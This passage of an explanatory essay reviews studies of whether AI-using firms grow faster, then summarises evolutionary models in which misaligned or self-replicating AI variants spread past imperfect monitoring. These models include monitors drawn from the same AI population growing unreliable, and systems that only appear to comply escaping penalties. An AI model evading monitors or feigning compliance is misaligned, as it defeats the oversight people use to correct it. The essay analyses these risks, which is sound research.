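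If every firm has the same AI, a lasting advantage has to come from something else. Patel expects it to come from data and industry knowledge that competitors can't copy, such as Tesla's driving records. Catalini and colleagues expect the sources to include reliable records of which answers were right. The overseen firm's accountants produce such records every time they correct a draft, so oversight could give the firm an asset that its rival can't buy.

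### Whether AI users have grown faster

Studies have examined whether firms that adopt AI grow faster, which is a different question from whether profit produces more growth in those firms. A firm that uses AI might grow because it has a better product, even if b, the effect of profit on growth, stays the same.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) report the best-known early result in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They followed American public companies from 2010 to 2018 and measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 19.5 percent more sales over the eight years, or about 2.2 percent a year. The extra growth began two to three years after the investment and was stronger in larger firms. To test whether AI was the cause, they used companies' existing hiring ties to universities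 strong in AI research, and the result held.

However, these companies still grew by hiring. Employment rose by 18.1 percent, almost as much as sales, and sales per worker did not change. The growth came mainly from new products. A 2026 working paper by Morse and Nain similarly reports that output, profit and employment grew faster at firms whose innovations absorb AI, and that automation was not the main reason.

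Newer surveys of large samples show little effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or sales per employee over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, which would be growth without hiring, but very little of it. The executives answered before the much stronger models of 2026 came out.

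Large companies with more advanced AI use seem more profitable. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found that 11 percent of these firms had AI deeply integrated into their business in 2025. Profit margins followed a J-curve, with a dip in the early stages of adoption and higher margins among the firms that had gone furthest. Revenue per employee and capital spending did not differ significantly. If the profitable adopters were investing their profits in new capacity, we might expect more capital spending, though a firm that rents its computing would usually record it as an operating cost.

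*When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Larridin, a company that tracks AI adoption. Companies that described their AI use most specifically in official filings had revenue growth 8.0 percentage points higher than those that described it least specifically. But none of the study's measures of AI use was associated with better operating margins. AI may have helped these companies grow without first making them more profitable.

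Among small businesses in the PYMNTS survey, 68 percent of frequent AI users had higher revenue in 2025, compared with 37 percent of those who rarely or never used it, but growing firms may have more reason to try AI. Six in ten users said they produced more work without adding staff, which is closer to what Patel describes. In the JPMorganChase Institute's data on 124,000 small businesses, regular AI users made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*).

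Randomized experiments give better evidence of cause, but the ones available here cover only one company. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of generative AI in several parts of a large online retailer. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3 percent increase, depending on the task and how well the retailer had done it before.

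Medvi, a telehealth start-up with two employees, was on track for about $1.8 billion in revenue in a year, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI and the Economy* (2026). If both employees worked 2,000 hours a year and spent all of it checking the AI's work, they would have one minute for every $7,500 of sales. Doctors and others outside the company may do some of the checking, so its headcount doesn't show how much oversight it has. A single extreme case is also weak evidence of how AI-based start-ups usually grow.

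Firms may also grow less predictably when they use AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of company data on AI, includes a French study in which AI use made productivity growth more volatile, mainly at firms that bought their AI. If this volatility extends to sales, owners will find it even harder to tell from competitors' results whether oversight is losing them clients.

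Researchers could test Patel's claim about profit directly by estimating b separately for firms whose largest cost is computing and for similar firms whose largest cost is wages. If Patel is right, an extra point of margin should bring more growth in the first group.

### Selection among machines

If selection acted on AI systems directly, a weak link between profit and growth would not protect firms that keep costly human oversight. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Production uses up machines, so each one has to make one replacement to keep the total steady. A machine's software determines how many new machines it makes before it switches to consumer goods, and the machine copies that software onto each new one.

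Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.01 new machines instead of 1. The number of its descendants grows by 1 percent every generation, and people get slightly fewer goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop this. Nobody pays for the faulty machine's offspring, so its owner loses money by giving it electricity, and the fault dies out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the fault spreads until the only stable outcome is reached, where machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

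Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome is the same at every level of transparency short of perfect. In this version, buyers see a slightly inaccurate reading of how many machines the seller's machine produced. They can reject machines with abnormal readings, but a machine with a small enough fault almost always gives a normal one.

In the table's example, the reading can be wrong by up to 10 percent or up to 1 percent of normal output, large errors are rarer than small ones, and buyers scrap every machine with an abnormal reading.

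| Extra machines made by the faulty type | Growth per generation, errors up to 10% | Growth per generation, errors up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.1% | −100% |
| 1% | +0.5% | −49.5% |
| 0.1% | +0.095% | −0.4% |
| 0.01% | +0.01% | +0.005% |

More accurate readings stop larger faults but always leave room for smaller ones. They also greatly slow the spread, which matters because the theorem establishes where the economy ends up but not how long that takes. The fastest-spreading fault takes about 1,900 generations to go from one machine in a million to one in a hundred when readings are off by up to 10 percent, and about 184,000 when they are off by up to 1 percent.

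Weak selection among firms makes no difference here. Every firm in the model has one machine and earns zero profit, so the result would be the same if b were zero. Only the machines multiply, and firms buy and sell them while maximizing profit as usual. People keep control of the electricity, but that doesn't help if they can't tell which machines to unplug.

This result assumes that machines pass on their own software, people can't rewrite it, and only market prices keep faulty machines in check. It also assumes that measurement errors become smoothly rarer as they approach their maximum size. If all errors within the range were equally likely, accurate enough readings could stop small faults too. Today, a developer usually chooses which AI model to release and copies it from a master version, so the tax firm's AI doesn't create its own successor. Ely and Szentes give AI's role in building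 new AI as a present-day example, and their model becomes more relevant as that role grows.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) adds a condition under which people could keep control. It assumes that AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share of the resources, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Misaligned variants spread if their expected penalty is smaller than that share. Suppose the share is 10 percent. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30 percent of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 15 percent and misaligned variants die out. If monitors catch only 30 percent of them, the expected penalty is 9 percent and they spread.

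Penalties can work in Mohseni's model because misaligned variants differ sharply from aligned ones, while the faults in Ely and Szentes's model can be as small as needed to escape notice. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, the protection weakens because they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. In the example with the 15 percent penalty, misaligned variants take over once they exceed a third of the population.

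*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines what happens after people stop controlling which AI systems can multiply. Good behavior established through that control fades unless people keep rewarding the systems that help them. If helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5 percent and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value over that human generation. Other simulations took 12 to 45 human generations to settle. Lo and Zhao also find that harsh penalties can backfire when monitors make mistakes, because the penalties then favor systems that only appear to comply.

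Neither paper models competition between firms that oversee their AI and firms that don't, but Mohseni counts developers who retire a bad model and customers who leave it as sources of penalties. Accountants who catch a model misbehaving and report it would make both responses more likely. Their reports would also protect clients of a firm that uses the same model without oversight, even though that firm pays nothing for the checking.
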